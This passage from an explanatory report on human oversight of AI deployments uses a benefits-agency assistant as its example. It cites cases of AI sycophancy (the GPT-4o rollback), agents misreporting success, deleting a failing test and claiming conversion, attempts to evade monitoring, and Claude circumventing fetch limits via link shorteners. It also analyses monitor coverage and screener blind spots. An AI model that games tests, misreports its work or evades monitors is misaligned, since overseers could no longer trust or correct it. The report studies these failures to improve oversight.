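The agency can still change its thresholds, but it should record the reason and apply the new ones only to later data. For example, it should halve them if it learns that a harmful answer costs people £800 on average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that someone must be responsible for each decision, since an alert otherwise cannot lead to an accountable verdict.

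### Fixed rules and professional judgement

According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers may follow predefined rules or use their own judgement, and an organisation may plan its interventions in advance or let an expert decide at the time.

One argument for rules is that people disagree about risk. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the same 125 coding actions as each. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Real reviewers might agree more closely, but if they differ even half as much, how a case is handled will depend on who is on duty. Rules also make decisions easier to audit, because anyone can check whether a limit was exceeded.

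However, a rule covers only the situations that its writers imagined. Long before the error rate reaches any limit, an official might notice that several harmless-looking replies misread the same new form. A calculated threshold may also leave out something that matters to professionals. According to *The threshold model revisited*, doctors have not widely used the threshold model because the probabilities at which it recommends treatment often seem implausibly far from those at which doctors treat patients. One explanation is that people do not simply maximise expected value and may, for example, try to avoid regret. Another is that researchers have misapplied the model. So a gap between the rule and practice does not by itself show which is wrong.

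The agency could combine the two by treating its thresholds as the latest point for action. Officials could act earlier on their own judgement, but would need a second person's written agreement to keep the assistant running beyond a limit. The drawback is more needless interruptions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts it as a false alarm to stop work when no written rule has been broken, and recommends raising the concern with the person whose decision it is.

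That works if this person answers quickly. If not, the official could hand the topic to colleagues while waiting, which costs about £125 an hour (£3,000 a day). Switching off the whole assistant would cost about £10,000 an hour, so the agency has good reason to reserve that decision for a manager, provided one is always on call.

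## Intervening: who acts, how fast and by what means

A threshold determines when the agency should act, but the result depends on what its staff can do at that moment. According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers need authority, skill and the willingness to take responsibility, and even then intervening may take too much effort, cost too much or carry its own risks.

### From correcting one answer to shutting down

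The table lists the main interventions from narrowest to widest, with the agency's costs where earlier examples supply them.

| Action | What it requires | What it costs | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one answer | The right answer and a way to reach the enquirer | A few minutes of an official's time | Anything the person did before the correction arrived |
| Block an action | A check that runs before the action takes effect | A short delay, and a retry after a false alarm | Earlier actions that the check let through |
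| Pause a session | A way to freeze one task and keep a record of its progress | The user waits, and the work stays half-finished | Messages already sent and files already changed |
| Restrict uses or users | Separate controls for each topic, tool or group of users | £3,000 a day for a topic with 500 enquiries | Wrong answers already given on that topic |
| Return to an earlier version | A saved copy that still works | The loss of later improvements | Advice that people have already followed |
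| Shut down | A switch that works even if the assistant does not, and another way to serve people | About £10,000 an hour | All earlier harm, and the harm to people who now get no answer |

A wider intervention prevents more future harm but does not help people who have already received a wrong answer. If an agency's assistant has told 500 people that they have two months to appeal against a decision, when they have 28 days, shutting it down protects only people who would have asked later. The agency also has to contact the 500, which it can do only if it has recorded who received which answer.

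Stopping an AI system can also cause harm. If an official interrupts an AI agent halfway through paying 300 claims, someone has to find out which claims it has paid before restarting it. Otherwise some people may get their money twice and others not at all.

Returning to an earlier version of the assistant can bring back old errors, such as an out-of-date income limit. The agency can avoid this by storing the model, its instructions and the payment table separately, so that staff can restore only the faulty part. It should also check that the supplier still offers the old model.

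### How much time there is

An intervention prevents a harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the harm occurs.

People can often meet this limit when the harm is slow. Suppose 40 people a day get the wrong appeal deadline. The daily sample of 200 answers will include one of these errors about every two and a half days. If officials catch 60% of the errors in the sample, they will find the first one after about four days on average. If they then take one day to confirm the error and decide what to do, and two days to contact everyone, they will finish in about seven days, well within the 28.

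The agency should also plan for slow detection. One time in 20, detection alone will take more than 12 days, which brings the total to about 16. That is soon enough for someone who asked on the day their decision arrived, but too late for someone who asked with only a week left to appeal. Protecting the second person requires faster detection, and a nightly test question about appeal deadlines would probably reveal the mistake within a day.

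A person cannot act in time to stop harm that takes less than a second. If the agency let the assistant send emails, a fault could make it send claimants' details to the wrong people at ten emails a second. An official who was watching might take a minute to notice, decide and press the stop button. By then, 600 emails would have gone out, and the agency could not get them back. Even an official who did all this in 15 seconds would be too late to stop 150 of them.

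| Protection | Emails sent before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| An official who reacts within a minute | 600 |
| The same official, with a limit of 20 emails a minute | 20 |
| An automatic stop that reacts within a second | 10 |
| A filter that compares each email's claim number with its recipient | None, if it recognises the fault |

Only the filter can prevent the first leak. The limit on emails doesn't detect the fault, but it gives the official time to act. It also obstructs legitimate mass emails, such as when the agency needs to tell 5,000 people about new payment rates. Someone must be able to raise the limit for a few hours, and someone must remember to lower it again.

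### Handing over to a person

An automated system may register high uncertainty and still continue, unless its designers have built in a rule for handing over to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, rejects as unfounded organisations' common assumption that a system will alert a person when it meets something it can't handle.

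The person who has to intervene may not be ready either. In 2009, ice on the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 caused the autopilot to disengage, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand. They did not recognise that it had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. EDPS attributes this partly to inadequate training for flying without automation. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction had kept her from reacting in time, but also criticised Uber's system for doing too little to keep her attention on the road.

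Better training might have helped the pilots, but Uber's driver needed a task that kept her attentive. Both accidents happened within seconds or minutes. A benefits official usually has more time, but one who takes over a topic after a year without practice will also make mistakes at first. The handover should include the enquirer's own words, what the assistant has already told them and any deadline, taken from the log rather than the assistant's summary.

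The agency also needs a fallback for a complete shutdown. Three minutes of an official's time costs £2 and answering an enquiry from scratch costs £6, so each answer takes about nine minutes. Forty officials could therefore answer about 2,100 enquiries a day, roughly a tenth of the usual number. The agency has to decide beforehand whom to answer first, such as people with a deadline that week or no money for food. Everyone else could get a page with the current payment rates and a date by which to expect a reply.

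A fallback that nobody has tested may not work. The agency could switch the assistant off for an hour on a quiet morning and record how long automatic replies continue and how many urgent enquiries reach an official. The test might also show that the officials' search tool runs on the same supplier's model and fails at the same time.

### Who may stop the system

Some overseers must monitor a system but have no power to change what it does. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

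People with formal power to intervene can also find it hard to use in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

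Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. It also makes them convenient to blame. The EDPS uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by letting the blame fall on the nearest operator.

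The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failures, so they do not show how often overseers with real authority succeed. It also cites an experiment by the European Commission's research service that suggests authority alone is not enough. The 1,400 participants, all professionals in recruitment and lending, were no more likely to follow an AI system's recommendations when it was designed to be fair, and they tended to put their company's interests first. An official who is free to stop the assistant may still hesitate if managers care mainly about waiting times.

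The benefits agency could let any official correct an answer, pause a conversation or hand over a topic without asking, and leave a full shutdown to the on-call manager. But if a reply reveals another person's claim and the manager doesn't answer the phone, the agency could let the official shut the system down for 30 minutes. A false alarm would then cost at most £5,000. The agency should promise in writing not to punish anyone for a mistaken shutdown made in good faith.

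More people should have to agree to restart a system than to stop it, because someone has just found a reason to distrust it. The EDPS describes a "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks an important decision. The two people can reach their verdicts separately, as in double review.

The agency also needs a list of people to inform. Staff on the telephone line should hear first, because worried people will soon call them. The supplier needs to know in case its other customers have the same fault, and the people who received wrong answers need to know what to do.

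### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests for release measured it.

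OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update because users had reacted well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Users' reactions were weak evidence about this fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's replies, and its A/B tests also looked at such ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, that preference can help cause sycophancy and then make it look like an improvement.

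OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night, staff quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

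The quick change to the instructions gave users some protection before the full rollback. Even so, the update had been fully available for more than two days before OpenAI acted. According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Neither account estimates how many of these users received sycophantic replies or acted on them, and restoring the old model could not undo those actions.

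OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI wrote these accounts itself, after it knew that the testers had been right, and it doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If this happened often, blocking every update that made testers uneasy would also delay many useful ones. An early trial with volunteers is a reasonable compromise, because the company can look for the cause of the unease before hundreds of millions of people depend on the model.

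### Legal duties in the European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires some forms of oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. An assistant that only explains the benefit rules might not be high-risk. The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work.

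The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, notice faults and override or reverse their outputs. Overseers must also be able to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

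The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Deployers who have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

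*Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis from In Principle, points out that no provision of the EU AI Act expressly requires deployers to exercise oversight. Article 26 only specifies what kind of person should do it. The analysis argues that deployers still have this duty because they must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures.

Once a system is on the market, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* summarises the deadlines. Providers must report as soon as they establish that the system probably caused the incident, and within 15 days of learning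 of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

These deadlines are for notifying the authorities, and most are far too long to prevent harm. An agency could meet them all and still let an error run for two weeks, so it needs its own, shorter time limits.

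Most of the duties do not apply yet, because a 2026 EU amendment (available on EUR-Lex) postponed Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as assessing benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

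The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology laws, lists them as applying to providers of some high-risk products since 2 August 2026. However, the EU did postpone other rules, including those that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how far authorities can enforce the two articles before those definitions apply.

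The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but it has rules for federal agencies. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards, train the people who operate them and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. They must also give the people affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and had to stop using any non-compliant system unless they obtained a waiver.

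Private companies face rules specific to their industries. Manufacturers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, normally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. They have only five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

### Reviewing the failure and resuming

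Staff should save a copy of a faulty system, along with its instructions and logs, before they repair or replace it, because the work may destroy evidence of what went wrong. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the AI Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents but bars them from altering the system in a way that could affect later inquiries until they have told the authorities.

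The EDPS advises investigators to look beyond the person who missed the alert and ask whether there were too many alerts, whether the procedures were clear and whether messages reached the right people. In the case of the wrong appeal deadline, an official may have read and approved one of the answers. Blaming that official would not explain why nobody had updated the assistant after the rule changed, or why the nightly test had no question about appeals.

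The agency can also compare the actual times with its time budget. If officials found the error after four days but took nine more to agree on a correction, hiring more reviewers would not help much. Letting someone approve corrections without a meeting would be better.

To decide when the assistant can resume answering questions on the affected topic, the agency could let it draft replies while officials continue to answer the enquirers themselves. Suppose officials took over because more than 1.5% of the assistant's answers on the topic were harmful, and that they catch 60% of harmful drafts. If they read 330 drafts, which takes about 16 hours, and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the rate is now below 1.5%.

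But an assistant that has returned to its normal rate of 0.1% would still fail this test about 18% of the time. The agency could instead read 530 drafts and allow one to be harmful. This gives the same confidence and takes about 26 hours. A normal assistant would pass about 96% of the time. The agency should choose between the two tests before reading any drafts, because reading more only after a failure makes it easier for a bad assistant to pass.

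The agency should also know the cause of the fault and confirm that the repaired assistant answers the original enquiries correctly. If it cannot find the cause, the assistant may have passed the test only because the fault comes and goes. Whether or not the agency finds the cause, the assistant could start with 50 of the topic's 500 daily enquiries while officials read every reply. If a fault again made 10% of the answers harmful, about five people a day would receive a harmful answer instead of about 50, and officials would have a 95% chance of noticing the fault on the first day.

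## When there is more output than people can read

The benefits agency spends ten staff hours reading 200 of the assistant's daily answers. Reading all of them would take 125 full-time officials. If the number of users doubles, reading everything will take 250 officials, but the sample the agency needs to estimate the error rate will hardly change.

### What grows with traffic

To work out a sample size, statisticians start with the number *n*₀ that they would need if the supply of answers were unlimited. They then reduce it to allow for the actual number of answers, *N*:

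*n* = *n*₀ / (1 + (*n*₀ − 1)/*N*).

For an error rate of 1%, estimated to within a fifth of its true value, *n*₀ is about 9,500.

| Answers a month | Sample needed | Hours to read the sample | Hours to read every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (now) | 9,360 | 468 | 30,000 |
| 6 million | 9,493 | 475 | 300,000 |
| 60 million | 9,506 | 475 | 3 million |

If traffic grew a hundredfold, the agency would have to read only 146 more answers a month. But the sample would help a much smaller share of the people who get wrong answers. It would contain about 94 of the 6,000 wrong answers at the present level of traffic, and about 95 of the 600,000 at the higher level. To catch every error, a person or an automated system has to check every answer, and that work grows in proportion to the traffic.

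The sample also has to grow if the agency limits the number of people harmed instead of the rate. If it accepts at most 20 harmful answers a day and traffic grows tenfold, the harm rate must fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. Estimating the lower rate to within a fifth takes about 960,000 readings instead of 96,000. More traffic may also bring new languages and topics, each of which needs its own sample.

### Reading time at Anthropic

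Anthropic's staff already have far more AI output than they can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

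Even non-technical employees would need about half the working week to read everything their agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the study's estimates by department, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
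| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who set aside four hours a week would read less than 1% of this output. Some of it may not need reading, because programmers can test code by running it. But checking takes longer than reading. The agency's officials need three minutes to check each answer because they also have to look up the rule.

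*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that employees' use of Claude for "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions. Meta-work includes managing agents, building monitoring tools and checking output. The share of sessions does not show how much of the working day people spend managing agents.

The study also found that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, objects that this figure includes time when the person had gone home for the night. The reading estimates do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that attention is scarce.

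Engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. That is encouraging, but engineers reverse only the mistakes they notice. If they read less of the code, the reversal rate could stay low while more mistakes remained.

All of this comes from one unusual company, Anthropic, which makes the agents and benefits if other companies follow its example. One employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. Other employers may not reach the same ratios, but they can calculate their own from their agents' output.

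### What Anthropic reports about its oversight

Anthropic's staff cannot read everything, so automated monitors check what its agents do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, proposes ways for AI developers to measure this kind of oversight. Coverage is the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor, review latency is how long a review takes, and the escalation rate is how often monitoring leads to further action.

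*Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the proposal, gives Anthropic's figures for August 2026. Coverage was 100%, monitors blocked one in 50,000 actions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on the company's most-used internal platform alone.

If each of those agents took one action a minute around the clock, they would take roughly 300 million actions a week. The monitors would block about 6,000 of them, and people would review only about one case for every six million actions.

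That could be enough if the agents rarely do anything harmful and the monitors catch nearly all of it. The published figures cannot establish either condition. A monitor that approved everything would also have 100% coverage and an even lower block rate. Park notes that outsiders would need to know what share of known misbehaviour the monitors catch, and that independent testers would have to try to get past the monitors. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

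### How automated screening works

In automated screening, a program scores every output, sends those above a cut-off to people and lets the rest through. At the selective setting described earlier, the benefits agency's program would flag 96 answers a day, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones. The other four would be among the 19,904 it did not flag.

The cut-off determines what people never see. Anthropic uses Claude to screen alerts about the software that tests and releases its code. Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives an example of a rule Claude might follow. If the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a planned release, Claude calls the engineer on duty. Otherwise, it records the alert in a file. Under that rule, an error rate of 1.9% could continue all night without Claude calling anyone. Staff can also report problems themselves, which is how Anthropic learned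 in one case that 44 tests were missing.

A screener may also share the system's mistakes, especially if both run on the same model. Suppose that 15 of the assistant's 20 harmful answers quote outdated payment rates and the other five misread a complicated household. The screener catches 14 of the outdated rates because it can look them up in the official table, but only two of the misread households because it misreads the other three in the same way. It catches 80% of the harmful answers overall, but if the agency corrects the payment rates, it will catch only 40% of the harmful answers that remain.

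monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, write that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies. Neely recommends a second check by a different system. This helps only if the two systems make different mistakes, which the agency could test by giving both the same set of known errors.

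A screener, like a model grader, can become less accurate when a supplier updates the model it checks. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent's misbehaviour, and many of them are weakening in new models, some faster than the institute expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

### What reviewers miss when software selects the cases

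Officials who read only flagged answers may lose their sense of what an ordinary answer looks like. At the selective setting, one in six answers they see is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 overall. If a flag comes with a reason, they may check only that point and miss a second mistake.

The agency can reduce these problems by mixing flagged and unflagged answers without labelling them. Officials have time to read 200 answers, so they can read all 96 flagged ones and 104 that the program passed. If they know which ones the program passed, they may assume those are fine and read them less carefully.

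Summaries also select what reviewers see, and an agent's summary of its own work can hide the part that needs checking. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of them, and about 2% contained severe attempts to evade monitoring. In one session, an agent that had to update a set of tests deleted one it could not get to work. It then reported that it had converted the tests, so a reviewer who read only the final report would have had no reason to object.

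### Estimating what the screener misses

Random audits of unflagged answers can show how many errors get past the screener. If officials audit *a* of the *U* unflagged answers and find *m* harmful ones, then

estimated misses = *U* × *m*/*a*.

Suppose officials audit 104 unflagged answers a day for 60 days, 6,240 in total, and find one harmful answer. They would estimate that the screener misses 19,904 × 1/6,240, or about 3.2, harmful answers a day. Since officials also confirm 16 harmful answers a day among the flagged ones, the screener's estimated hit rate is 16/19.2, or 83%.

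That looks close to the true figure of 80%, but a single case is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 18 misses a day, so the hit rate could be from 47% to over 99%. The calculation also assumes that officials recognise every harmful answer they read.

The agency can measure the hit rate more precisely with seeded errors. If it puts 200 known harmful answers through the screener and the screener flags 160, the hit rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. But seeded errors cannot reveal new kinds of error, so the agency also needs random audits.

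Officials could also concentrate their audits just below the cut-off. Suppose three of the four missed answers are among the 1,000 unflagged answers with the highest scores. If officials read 84 of those 1,000 and 20 of the other 18,904 each day, they will find a harmful answer about every four days, instead of every 48 days with a simple random audit.

But they will learn less about low-scoring answers. If they find nothing harmful among the 1,200 low-scoring answers they read in 60 days, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 47 harmful answers a day in that group. The agency should therefore use extra audits near the cut-off to improve the screener, but keep enough of the random audit to detect harmful answers the screener cannot recognise.

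### Queues, expertise and harms across many conversations

A review team can become a bottleneck before it runs out of capacity. An official who takes three minutes per case can review 20 an hour. If cases arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard model of queues gives the average time from a case's arrival to a decision as

1 / (20 − cases arriving per hour) hours.

The average delay is six minutes with ten cases an hour, half an hour with 18, and an hour with 19. With 20 or more, the queue keeps growing. A change in the benefit rules could raise the number of flagged answers from 15 to 19 an hour, which would increase the average delay from 12 minutes to an hour just when mistakes are most common.

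Hiring more reviewers helps only if they can recognise the errors. Some engineers at Anthropic worry that they are losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code. The company is also training fewer beginners, with junior staff falling from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires. Hochstein warns that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it hired only experienced officials to check the assistant and stopped training people to answer enquiries.

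Some harms do not appear in any single conversation. Suppose the assistant mentions a hardship fund in 60% of its replies to men and 50% of its replies to equally eligible women. Each reply could be correct, because none of the enquirers asked about the fund. The agency would need about 390 replies to each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with an ordinary significance test. Software could count how often the replies mention the fund, but officials would have to think of comparing men with women and decide what to do about the result.

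Agents can also divide a task so that nobody sees all of it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes agents that pass dozens of tasks to sub-agents. One reviewer at an agency may see a sub-agent collect addresses, while a colleague sees another prepare an email. Without a record that connects the two actions, neither can tell that the addresses are about to be sent outside the agency.

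### Should people approve every consequential action?

Writers and organisations disagree about how to use people's limited attention. Some hold that software may handle routine work, but a person must approve every action with serious consequences. That person can stop a harmful action before it does any harm, and the organisation knows who made the decision. Neely adds that an organisation learns what its system does by reading every output early in a deployment.

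This is feasible if the list of consequential actions is short. If 200 of the assistant's replies each day tell people they have no right to appeal, officials could check those replies before they go out, which would take all ten hours of their reading time.

It is harder to decide in advance which actions belong on the list. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Most people would list submitting the form as a consequential action, but few would list shortening a link, which is harmless in most other situations. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal impact, but they show that an action's importance can depend on why the agent takes it.

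The other objection is that people approve too readily, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment. The software company Unless argues in *Approval is not oversight* (2026) that approval requests become a queue that people learn to clear. The company prefers limits that an organisation sets in advance and software enforces, with a record of what the system did.

The experiment used a stream of mostly routine requests, so it does not show how well an official would judge three serious decisions a day. Required approval therefore makes most sense for rare, irreversible actions, provided that the organisation plants faulty requests to test whether its approvers refuse them.

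### Should people watch and interrupt?

Another approach is to keep a human on the loop, following the task as a whole instead of approving dozens of harmless steps. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, the company argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so people do not have to notice every problem themselves.

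But an agent that has misunderstood a task may be confident and have no reason to ask for help. When agents do ask, they may not distinguish urgent requests from trivial ones. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

Watching also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. If one person divides an hour equally among six agents, each goes unwatched for 50 minutes. Even with perfect attention, the person would see a brief harmful action as it happened only about one time in six. Dividing time this way suits slow work with mistakes that people can undo, such as editing a document when an earlier version is saved.

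### Should software check everything and people audit it?

If software checks every action, people can spend their time auditing the checks and investigating serious cases. Software does not get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. For a service that gives 20,000 answers a day, automated checking is the only one of these approaches that examines every answer at a reasonable cost.

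The weakness of relying on a screener is that people must trust a check whose failures they rarely see. Two months of random audits at the benefits agency could not establish whether the screener missed almost none of the harmful answers or half of them. If the agency mainly fears a disaster that would happen once in a million answers, audits will almost certainly never find one. It may also be unclear who is responsible for a harmful answer that the screener passed, because no person decided to send it.

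Limits on what a system can do make these failures less damaging. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) uses the term "blast radius" for the damage an agent could do, and describes how the company tries to limit it. If the benefits assistant has no access to claimants' addresses, it cannot leak them, even if the screener fails. But the agency would lose some useful functions, such as having the assistant confirm where a letter will go.

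Automated checking with human audits is the most practical way to handle large numbers of moderately harmful errors. The agency should name an official responsible for the cut-off and publish the results of its audits and seeded tests. If it reports only coverage and the number of blocked answers, outsiders cannot judge whether the arrangement works.

### When should an organisation refuse to deploy a system?

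If nobody can oversee a system effectively, an organisation can decide not to use it. Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

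Green would let government agencies use some algorithms, but he proposes that an agency first justify using one for the decision in question and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the proposal through a democratic process. The agency would have to prove its case before anyone was harmed, instead of leaving individual officials to catch the algorithm's mistakes afterwards.

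One reply is that oversight could still succeed even though existing reviewers have performed poorly. For example, physicians who saw warnings about specific recommendations did better than those who did not. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of AI* (2023), accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes principles for designing institutions that do not simply trust them. Laux also distinguishes decisions that a person must take part in from those that a person may correct afterwards, because different measures can improve each kind of oversight.

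These replies weaken the claim that oversight cannot work, but not Green's demand for evidence. An agency that thinks better training or warnings would help can test them before relying on them.

A more difficult objection is that refusing to deploy a system can also cause harm. Without the assistant, the agency's officials could answer only about a tenth of the daily enquiries. If they also made more mistakes than the assistant, even the people they helped would get wrong answers more often. Green's proposal allows for such comparisons, but public review takes time, and people who need advice would have to wait.

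The argument for refusal is strongest when the possible damage is very large. Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it considered the damage the model could do too great. It expected to release models of similar ability more widely once safeguards had improved and important computer systems had become harder to attack.

The benefits agency could use the same approach if a manager wanted the assistant to cancel claims by itself. Suppose the agency would accept one wrongful cancellation in 10,000. By the rule of three, officials would have to check 30,000 proposed cancellations and find no mistakes. At half an hour each, this would take 15,000 hours, or about nine months for ten officials.

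If officials wrongly cancel one claim in 100, the agency might accept an assistant that does no worse. Checking 300 proposed cancellations and finding no mistakes would then be enough, and would take 150 hours. The agency should measure its officials' error rate and choose the standard before the test begins. If it cannot run the test that standard requires, officials should continue to make the cancellations.
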